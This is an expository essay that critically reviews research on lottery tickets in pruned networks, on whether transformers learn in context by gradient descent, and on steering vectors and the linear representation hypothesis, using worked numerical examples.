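*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) confirmed earlier reports that the original experiment failed on larger networks. A 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, then pruned, reset to its starting weights and retrained, reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. The same connections with new random weights reached 73.4%, and randomly chosen connections reached 73.1%. Neither the choice of connections nor the starting weights gave the ticket much of an advantage.

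Changing the learning rate could make the tickets work again on CIFAR-10. But a lower rate reduced the accuracy of a full 20-layer residual network from 91.7% to 88.8%, so its ticket had a lower accuracy to match.

Rewinding was the remedy that worked on ImageNet. Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values at some early step $k$ instead of their values before training. Pruned versions of the 20-layer network matched the full one when $k$ was 500 steps, or 0.8% of training. The 50-layer network needed a $k$ of about 5.5% of training.

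Frankle and colleagues linked these successes to what they called stability. They made two copies of a network, trained them on the same examples in different random orders, and then blended the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions. With $E$ for the error rate, the instability is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big).$$

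If the blends make hardly more errors than the two trained copies, the order of the examples no longer affects which region of the loss landscape the network ends up in. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the blends' error rate was less than two percentage points higher. At the most extreme pruning levels they studied, tickets matched the full network only when they were stable. LeNet's tickets were stable from the start, and the larger networks' tickets became stable at about the step where rewinding began to work.

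This explains more than a list of successes and failures would. Frankle and Carbin chose the gentler learning rates in 2018 to make tickets work, without considering stability, and those settings turned out to make the tickets stable as well. But rewinding to a later step changes all the surviving weights as well as the stability, so stability could still be a sign of some other change that makes the tickets work.

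### Rearranging the connections

If a ticket depends on having the right connections, moving them should lower its accuracy. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* on tickets reset to their starting weights. They kept the number of connections in each layer but placed them at random within it. Accuracy did not drop in a 32-layer residual network or a 19-layer VGG network trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, choosing the connections by training on images with scrambled pixels and random labels also made little difference.

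Su and colleagues then skipped the search for tickets. They used a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of connections in deeper layers, and chose which ones to keep at random. With 90% of the connections removed, the residual network reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for the lottery ticket and 94.6% for the full network. Keeping the same share in every layer gave 91.8%. For these tickets, the useful information in the mask was how many connections to keep in each layer.

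The new result applies to tickets reset to their starting weights in networks trained at a fairly high learning rate of 0.1. The original experiment often fails under these conditions anyway, as it did for this residual network. The new result does not overturn the earlier one on Lenet, where new starting weights clearly hurt performance.

It also does not carry over to tickets that keep what they learned in training. Su and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the final trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule. Shuffling the weights among the surviving connections lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 92.4%, and choosing the connections with half the data lowered it to 93.0%. Su and colleagues did not try moving the connections, a harsher check, on this variant, because they expected it to do at least as much damage. They mention an earlier paper in which moving the connections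 hurt heavily pruned tickets that had been rewound.

### Relearning an old solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, asked what rewound tickets learn. They trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet and pruned 80% of its weights during training, which produced an accurate network they called the pruned solution. They then rewound the surviving weights to their values at about the sixth pass through the data and retrained them. For comparison, they trained the same connections from random weights and produced other pruned solutions from different random starts. A network's disagreement is the share of test images on which its answer differs from the original pruned solution's.

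| Network | Test accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original pruned solution | 75.60% | – |
| Rewound ticket | 75.73% | 9.4% |
| Same connections, random weights | 71.16% | 20.3% |
| Other pruned solutions | 75.65% | 16.2% |

The ticket was as accurate as the other pruned solutions, but its predictions matched those of the original pruned solution much more often. Its final weights were also more than five times closer to the original solution's than those of the network that started from random weights, and blending the ticket's weights with the original solution's did not raise the loss. Combining the predictions of five tickets raised accuracy by only 0.54 points, because they made largely the same mistakes, while combining those of five separately pruned networks raised it by more than two points.

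Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from. They found the same pattern on handwritten digits with a small network reset to its very first weights, so it is not just an effect of rewinding. These measurements show only that tickets end up near the old solution. Evci and colleagues also cite work by Maene, Li and Moens that comes closer to testing the cause, in which tickets could not find good solutions when the experimenters pushed them away from the old one.

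This counts against the idea of a lucky draw. A ticket starts near a good solution because its connections were chosen using that solution, which the full network had already found. The conjecture was supposed to explain how the full network found it, and that remains an open question.

### Did rewinding refine the hypothesis or rescue it?

Rewinding added an adjustable number, $k$, to the hypothesis after the original version had failed, much as Newton's defenders could adjust the flatness of the sun to fit Mercury's orbit. If $k$ can be any step, the new version can hardly fail, because rewinding to the last step returns the trained and pruned network, which researchers already knew could be accurate.

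The claim is informative only if $k$ must be small, and it was. Nobody had reason to assume that a heavily pruned network could complete the last 94% of training on ImageNet by itself. The rewound version is a real refinement as a claim about when pruned networks become trainable.

Rewinding does not support the claim that winning tickets succeed because of lucky initial weights. By the fifth pass through ImageNet, the 50-layer network has processed more than six million images, and its weights are no longer a random draw. Frankle and colleagues acknowledged this by calling rewound networks "matching" rather than "winning tickets". *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) also describes rewinding as a way of bypassing the original condition.

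Frankle's view of the research area also changed. In 2018, he and Carbin hoped that people would learn to prune networks as early as possible to save on training. Two years later, he and his colleagues suggested that the best time to prune might be after some training. In another 2020 paper, they examined several methods that prune before training and found that shuffling the connections within layers did not make those methods perform worse either. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that Frankle and his colleagues thought these shared failures might point to a fundamental weakness in pruning at initialization.

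### Moving a mask to a new network

A mask from one network usually works badly in another that started from different random weights. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed that this happens because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In the pruned spam network, the first unit handles links and the second handles capitals, but from another random start they might take the opposite roles. The old mask would then delete the two connections that matter most. This explanation led to a new prediction, that swapping the units in the mask should fix the problem.

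The idea that separately trained networks find similar solutions with their units in a different order came from earlier research on blending networks. It had support of its own, and the prediction could easily have failed. To test it, Adnan and colleagues trained two full networks and paired up units that responded similarly to the same images. They reordered the first network's mask to match, and used it to prune the second network and train it again. These are their results with 95% of the weights removed:

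| Network and data | Rewound to | Mask unchanged | Mask reordered | Original ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, ImageNet | pass 25 of 80 | 60.77% | 62.77% | 68.07% |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-100 | pass 25 of 200 | 54.65% | 57.64% | 61.73% |
| 20 layers, 16 times wider, CIFAR-100 | pass 25 of 200 | 78.45% | 80.50% | 81.57% |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-100 | start | 54.04% | 55.12% | 55.71% |

Reordering the mask helped in every case. On ImageNet it closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the unchanged mask and the original ticket. On CIFAR-100 with rewinding, it closed 42% of the gap in the ordinary network and 66% in the wide one. The theory predicts this difference too, because units are easier to match accurately in wide networks. Poor matching may also explain the smaller gain on ImageNet, where Adnan and colleagues matched the units using only a small part of the data.

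Adnan and colleagues had some reason to expect the prediction to succeed. They note that Sharma and colleagues had already reused masks in this way for certain networks in 2024.

The last row shows a more serious limit. Without rewinding, even the original ticket does poorly, so a reordered mask has little advantage to transfer. Despite the paper's title, its good results come from networks that have already been trained for a while, almost a third of the full schedule on ImageNet. Misaligned units partly explain why masks don't transfer, but aligning them does not make the original hypothesis hold.

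### What a ticket preserves

Recent work has tried to find out which information in a ticket is useful. Oh and colleagues point to the signs of the weights. They took the mask and the signs of the surviving weights from a trained network and applied both to networks with new random weights. At first this failed, and they traced the failure to the normalization layers, whose learned scales and offsets (the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of batch normalization) had also gone back to their starting values. When they trained the original network to rely less on those learned values, new networks given its mask and signs could be trained to about the accuracy of the full network.

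This comes closer to the original goal than rewinding does, because the sizes of the weights are random. But the signs come from a trained network, so the new network still starts with part of a solution. If almost any random sizes work, a ticket's success cannot depend on its exact starting values.

Arora and Teuscher found tickets without repeated rounds of training and pruning. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for seven and a half passes through the data, froze its weights, and searched for a mask that kept the pruned network's outputs close to the full network's. With 1.44% of the weights left, their tickets reached 80.3% accuracy using as much computation as 320 passes through the data. Standard rewinding reached 80.9% but needed the equivalent of 3,058 passes. Unlike the tickets that Su and colleagues reset to their starting weights, these got worse when shuffled. So which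 individual connections are kept can matter early in training, at least after a few passes through the data.

The best evidence for anything like the original conjecture comes from much smaller networks. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden units, to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula has several groups of four inputs and is true if all the inputs in at least one group are on. A unit can detect a group by having positive weights on all four of the group's inputs. If the signs of the weights are random, about one unit in 16 does this for a given group before training, and another four in 16 have just one sign wrong.

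Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore measure how good a starting position was without waiting for the result of training, which the conjecture had provided no way to do. They found that training tends to develop patterns that were already close to correct, but it also abandons some promising ones, especially in units that already handle several groups. In one example, they kept a quarter of the weights in the main layer and reset them to their starting values. The network was 85.6% accurate before any retraining and 96.3% after it, compared with 97.8% for the full network. Retraining often moved the pattern for a group to a different unit, so the ticket did not preserve a fixed set of detectors.

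In these networks, then, training builds on favorable starting positions. Bebchuk and Shavit limit the claim to small networks that compute logical formulas. They knew in advance which patterns such a network needs, but nobody has a comparable list for a network that classifies photographs.

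## Whether language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent

A trained transformer can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes it using prompts of the form $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}})$. An unknown function maps each input $x_i$ to its label $y_i$, and the model has to predict the label of $x_{\text{query}}$.

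Developers trained language models to predict the next token and were surprised by in-context learning. Late in 2022, several groups proposed that the model runs gradient descent as it processes the prompt. On this view, the activations hold a small model of the task, and successive layers train that small model on the examples in the prompt.

People have used this idea to make three claims: that attention layers *can* carry out gradient descent, that small transformers trained on regression problems *do*, and that pretrained language models such as GPT do. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

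### One gradient step in one attention layer

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of every token it can draw on to get a score for each. It then adds up those tokens' values, each weighted by its score. Before this sum, standard attention passes the scores through softmax, which makes them positive and add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax.

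In a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, one linear attention layer reproduces one gradient step on a linear regression. With a single input, the regression looks for a weight $w$ that makes $wx$ close to $y$ for all $N$ examples. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i} (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

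Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the label at $x = 3$. With a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient descent step raises the weight by (0.1/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 0.5. The prediction is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Now let each example's key be its input and its value be its label, and let the query be 3. The attention layer multiplies the query by each key, multiplies the result by the value, and adds up: 0.05 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 1.5. The answers agree because

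$$\Big( \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i x_i \Big)\, x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i \, ( x_i \, x_{\text{query}} ).$$

Gradient descent adds up the examples before multiplying by 3, whereas attention multiplies first. The factor of 0.05 is part of the layer's weights, so training the transformer amounts to choosing the learning rate.

The construction needs each token to hold both an input and its label, but a prompt normally puts them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer can copy each label into the same token as its input. Adding layers gives more gradient steps, and a feed-forward layer before the attention layer lets the method fit curves as well as straight lines.

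Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave another construction for gradient descent, which takes several layers per step and uses one example at a time. They also proved that a transformer can carry out ridge regression, a standard statistical method, by updating an exact formula instead of following a gradient. Both results show only what a transformer can do, and such results are as easy to prove for a rival algorithm as for gradient descent.

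### What small transformers learn from regression problems

To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on an unlimited supply of random regression problems, each with ten examples that had ten inputs apiece. They compared its predictions with those of one gradient descent step, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 problems. The predictions were nearly identical, and they got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

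The trained weights also matched the construction after a simple rescaling. This is more informative than matching answers, because different algorithms can give the same answers. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones had the same loss as either. These results are strong evidence for the presence claim in a one-layer linear model.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied one linear layer on random regression problems. They proved that weights that carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different learning rates in different directions, achieve the lowest possible loss. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, this is an ordinary gradient step. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* later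 proved that training reaches these weights.

However, a single linear layer can do little except add up products of three numbers, so it has few alternatives to a gradient step. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved mostly weaker results. They showed that certain points where the loss is flat correspond to gradient steps, but they did not show that these points have the lowest loss or that training ends there.

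Deeper trained models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compared them with a variant called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. GD++ matched the trained models almost perfectly, but for a five-layer model this required tuning ten numbers, a learning rate and an amount of shrinking for each layer. Adding back softmax and layer normalization, which standard transformers have, made the match worse.

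Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. One was least squares, which finds the weight with the lowest loss. In the worked example that weight is 2, and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 6. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, so the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{10}{5 + \lambda}.$$

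With $\lambda = 1$ the prediction is 5. A one-layer transformer came closest to a single gradient step, but the match was not very close. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Matching the least-squares answer does not identify the transformer's algorithm, because gradient descent reaches the same answer if it runs long enough. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the transformer's activations. The sum of inputs times labels, which is 10 in the worked example, became readable at about the seventh layer, and the least-squares weights at about the twelfth. As a control, they trained a transformer on problems that all had the same weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt, and the probes did much worse on it. These results are good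 signs that the original transformer estimates weights. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use the sum of inputs times labels, so finding it is not evidence for one over the other.

### Layers that make progress too quickly

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the speed at which transformers and known algorithms approach the least-squares answer. Their main rival to gradient descent was iterative Newton's method. In the worked example, least squares divides 10 by 5. Newton's method avoids the division by starting with a guess $M$ for 1/5 and improving it:

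$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - 5M^2.$$

A first guess of 0.05 gives a weight of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as one gradient step. From there, the two methods make these predictions at $x = 3$:

| Further steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.50 | 2.63 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 4.58 |
| Newton's method | 1.50 | 2.63 | 4.10 | 5.40 | 5.94 |

Gradient descent removes a quarter of the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction of error that remains, so the total number of gradient steps needed to match it doubles with each iteration, reaching 16 at its last entry.

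With only one input, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 would reach the answer in one step. With several inputs, a single rate has to work in every direction. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, then at any rate low enough to converge in the sharper direction, each step removes at most 2% of the remaining error in the flatter one.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They extracted a prediction after every layer and found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, came closest to it. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton steps. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, including hundreds for some single layers.

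They then made half of the directions 100 times more variable than the rest, choosing new directions at random for each problem so that no fixed rescaling could help. Gradient descent now took about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer's predictions still matched those of Newton's method after 21 iterations.

This rules out the simple picture that each layer of such a model takes one ordinary gradient step, but it does not establish that the layers run Newton's method. Another second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature as well as slope, fit similarly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some method of this kind. They also mention that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method. If that variant counts as gradient descent, the gradient descent hypothesis survives but no longer implies slow progress,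 which was the prediction that failed.

### The claim about GPT

All of these transformers were trained on regression problems laid out as prompts. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made the much bolder claim that a language model trained on ordinary text does something like fine-tuning itself when it reads examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model by gradient descent.

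Their derivation also drops the softmax. The attention output then splits into a part from the examples and a part from everything else, and the examples have the same effect as adding a matrix to the layer's existing one:

$$W_{\text{with examples}} = W_{\text{without}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top},$$

where $v_i$ and $k_i$ are the value and key of each example token. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each made of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients". But nothing in the derivation makes the values errors, or says which loss they would reduce. The equation holds for any text and any weights, including random ones, so the case for the claim depends on the experiments.

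Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples in one pass, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. On average, putting the examples in the prompt also gave the right answer in more than 85% of the test cases that fine-tuning turned from wrong to right.

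This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in-context learning was far more accurate than fine-tuning. On a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The overlap on that dataset was 91.8%, close to in-context learning's overall accuracy. On some other datasets the overlap was well above the overall accuracy, but possibly just because some cases are easy for any method.

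A second measure was the cosine similarity between the changes the two procedures made to each attention layer's output. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with about zero for random changes.

Dai and colleagues also derived a new prediction. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step, so they added a fading average of earlier values to attention. They trained two models of 350 million weights, one with this change and one without. The change raised average in-context accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7% and made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

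The prediction could have failed, which counts in its favor. But the change also makes attention favor recent tokens, and as the paper points out, researchers already knew that this helps language models. Someone could therefore have expected the same improvement without connecting attention with gradient descent. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

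### The same comparison on untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled all the outputs to the same length before subtracting the output without examples, so part of that output remains in both of the changes being compared. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two large, unrelated random changes can score 0.25, more than either average in the original paper. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

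They then ran the comparison on a network with random weights. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so any similarity to fine-tuning must have another source. The table gives the corrected scores on five datasets for attention outputs and for attention scores, which determine how much each token contributes.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Scores, trained | Scores, untrained |
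|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On the similarity of attention outputs, the untrained network equaled or beat the trained one on every dataset but CB, so that similarity is no evidence that GPT has learned to run gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well, but on attention scores the trained network was ahead on three of the five datasets, and by a wide margin on SST5. Training does seem to produce some resemblance in attention scores, though a weak one.

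Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason to expect the two procedures to differ. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients from later layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. They designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer using only its own output. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. Both similarities are still low, and because the new version makes much larger updates, the paper does not establish whether its structure caused the improvement.

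### Order and sparse weights

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested the claim on LLaMA-7B, an open language model. They first compared its weights with those in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a model of LLaMA's size, that construction would set more than 99.99% of the weights that produce keys and queries to zero. Far fewer of LLaMA's weights were close to zero.

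This is a weak test. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that many sets of weights perform the same computation as theirs. A model could also store its tokens in a rotated form, which would remove most of the zeros without changing any prediction. And if only a few parts of a large model ran gradient descent, an average over whole layers would not reveal it.

The order of the examples gives a better test of whether the model is doing gradient descent. A full-batch gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order cannot matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than those of a model fine-tuned on the same articles. Results were similar for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

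Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in the original experiments on GPT, and then their order can matter. It makes no difference in the worked example because both examples fit the same line, so either order gives a prediction of 2.76. If the second example is changed to (2, 5), a full-batch step predicts 1.80 in either order. Taking the examples one at a time predicts 3.36 if (1, 2) comes first and 3.30 if it comes second.

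Shen and colleagues had anticipated this reply and also tested training on one example at a time and training with Adam. In-context learning was still more sensitive to the order of the examples than either method. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the examples, and sensitivity to order faded as training went on. Dai and colleagues had used a single pass. The result therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent for these models and makes long training an unlikely match for in-context learning, but in-context learning could still work like a single pass through the examples in order.

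Fine-tuning also needed far more data than in-context learning. LLaMA reached 42% accuracy on the news articles after fine-tuning on eight examples, and 69% after fine-tuning on 512. Shen and colleagues report that in-context learning did about as well with only a few examples. They suggest that the model recognizes the task from the examples and then draws on what it already knows about it.

### Inferring the task

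Xie and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2021, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. As Shen and colleagues summarize it, a language model learns many concepts, or tasks, during pretraining, and the examples in a prompt indicate which one applies. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each task and raises or lowers it according to how well the task fits the examples.

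In the worked example, changing those starting probabilities changes the prediction. Suppose the labels contain random noise with a variance of 1, and a model has seen only tasks with a weight of 1 or 2.5, equally often. Neither weight fits (1, 2) and (2, 4) exactly, but 2.5 fits better and gets a probability of about 87%. Averaging the two tasks' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, gives 6.9 at $x = 3$. If the model has instead seen weights of all sizes, spread around zero with a variance of 1, Bayesian inference gives the same answer as ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$, which is 5.

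Akyürek and colleagues tested this on their regression transformers. If the models behave like Bayesian predictors, the value of $\lambda$ that best describes them should equal the noise variance divided by the weight variance. They varied both, and the best-fitting $\lambda$ changed as predicted. A model that always used least squares would have failed this test. Models with few layers did not behave like Bayesian predictors even on problems without noise, presumably because they lacked the capacity.

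In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the Bayesian account to predict when a model recalls the tasks it trained on and when it generalizes to new ones. They described a transformer's answers as a mixture of two predictors, one based only on the training tasks and the other on the whole range of tasks they came from. The balance shifts during training, depending on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. This mixture closely matched the outputs of transformers throughout training without using their weights. It also yielded the new prediction, which held up, that the switch from generalizing to recalling takes disproportionately longer as the number of training tasks grows.

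The gradient descent account of language models has no success of this kind. But the Bayesian account describes which answers a model gives, not how its layers produce them. A transformer could reach the Bayesian answer through gradient steps, Newton's method or a method nobody has named, so evidence for the Bayesian account doesn't count against gradient descent.

### Context rewritten as a change of weights

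Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without Training*, showed that the effect of a prompt's context can be rewritten as a change to the weights of a feed-forward layer. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $a$ its input from the attention layer when the query stands alone, and $a'$ its input when the context comes first. Leaving aside details such as skip connections, define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a' - a)\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

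Then $(W + \Delta W)\, a = W a'$, so with the new weights the layer gives the same output for the query alone as the old weights give for the query with its context. Suppose the layer has a single weight of 2 and the context changes its input from 3 to 6. The output is 2 × 6 = 12. A weight of 4 with the old input of 3 would also give 12, so the context has the same effect here as raising the weight from 2 to 4.

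The equation holds whenever $a$ is not zero, whether the network is random or trained and whether the prompt contains gibberish or helpful examples. It therefore cannot explain why some models learn from some prompts and others do not. By Woodward's standard, it explains nothing about learning, because it does not show what would have been different in a model that failed to learn.

The weight change also depends on the query. If a second query gives the layer an input of 5, and the context changes that input to 6, the same context raises the weight from 2 to 2.4. Training, by contrast, produces one set of weights that the model uses for every query.

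Any change of weights is a gradient step on some loss, so calling the change a gradient step adds no information. For example, changing a weight from 2 to 4 is a step with a learning rate of 1 on the loss $-2w$. The claim becomes informative only if someone names the loss beforehand, as von Oswald and colleagues did when they chose the squared error on the examples in the prompt. This made their claim falsifiable, and its simplest version turned out to be false for deep models.

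The rewriting could still be a useful tool. For example, researchers could ask whether the changes for different queries are more alike in models that learn well from a prompt. The answer would depend on the models, so it could explain something that the equation alone cannot.

### What defenders can still claim

Defenders can reply that critics have attacked a claim the original work never made. Deutch and colleagues partly agree. In the regression studies, gradient descent trains a tiny model represented in the transformer's activations, while Dai and colleagues claim that it trains the transformer itself. Evidence against their claim about GPT therefore does not count against the regression results. Von Oswald and colleagues also wrote that they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

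That caveat is genuine, but their formal hypothesis covers transformers trained on next-token tasks in general, and they suggested that language models use similar mechanisms. Shen and colleagues concede that the universal claim they tested may be too strong. They tried fine-tuning only part of one middle or late layer, in case a small model was hidden there, and found similar gaps. They could not search every part of LLaMA, so it may still contain such a model.

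Another reply is that "gradient descent" describes what transformers do at a higher level, where the exact update rule does not matter. Akyürek and colleagues similarly asked what kind of algorithm matches a transformer's behavior before asking how its layers carry it out. At this level, the claim is roughly that a transformer forms an estimate of the task and improves it from layer to layer.

This weaker claim is still informative about how transformers learn in context, because it is true of the transformers but false of another network trained on the same regression problems. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, and found that its predictions did not improve from layer to layer and fitted recent examples better than early ones. But the weaker claim no longer favors gradient descent over Newton's method, and calling the process gradient descent suggests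 more than the evidence supports.

Probes could read the estimated weights from Akyürek and colleagues' regression models, but this does not show that the models use those weights to make predictions. Changing an estimate in the activations would test whether they do. If a model uses its estimate, replacing a 2 with a 3 should move the prediction at $x = 3$ from 6 to 9. The same experiment on a language model would first require someone to specify what the small model is and where to find it.

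## What successful steering shows about how a model represents concepts

In steering, researchers compute a list of numbers meant to represent a concept, such as politeness, and add it to a language model's activations while the model generates text. If the output becomes more polite, that does not by itself show that the model represents politeness with those numbers.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

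Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a popular recipe, which Rimsky and colleagues had introduced:

1. Collect questions that each have two possible answers, one that shows the behavior and one that does not.
2. Run the model on each question with each answer, and record one layer's activations at the position of the answer.
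3. For each question, subtract the activations for the answer without the behavior from those for the answer with it. The average of these differences is the steering vector.
4. While the model responds to a new prompt, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer.

With $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the two activations on question $i$, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the push, this is

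$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left( a_i^+ - a_i^- \right), \qquad a_{\text{steered}} = a + \lambda v.$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose polite answers to two questions give activations of (3, 4) and (5, 2), and rude answers give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The differences are (2, 2) and (4, 2), and their average, (3, 2), is the steering vector. If a new prompt produces (2, 1), adding the vector gives (5, 3), which should make the reply more polite, and subtracting it gives (−1, −1), which should make the reply ruder.

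### The linear representation hypothesis

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation of why steering works, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, so adding a direction adds the concept. The idea became prominent through older models that assign each word a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. In some of these models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This pattern is inconsistent, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

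The strong version of the hypothesis holds that networks represent *all* the features they use as linear directions, and the weak version holds that they represent *some* of them this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because if one concept turns out not to be linear, others still may be. For the same reason, a success with one concept in one model gives little support to claims about other concepts or later models.

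Park and colleagues formalized the linear representation hypothesis in 2024. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". In their version, the difference between the two words has the same direction in every pair, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that these three claims are connected.

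In a model's last layer, it is easy to see why adding a vector could work. The model has a list of numbers $u_y$ for each possible next token $y$. To score a token, it multiplies this list by the activation $h$ entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives $h \cdot u_y$. After softmax, the odds of one word over another are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

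Adding $v$ to the activation changes this by $v \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. If the differences within all the pairs are parallel, adding the same $v$ favors the feminine word in every pair. If $v$ is also perpendicular to the difference between English words and their French translations, adding it does not affect the choice between English and French. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this last requirement causal selectivity.

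Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, however. Stretching all the token lists and shrinking the activations to compensate would change the angles but leave every prediction the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues measure angles with the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. They found the perpendicular directions they expected. But Lee and colleagues report the later observation that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, which weakens this evidence.

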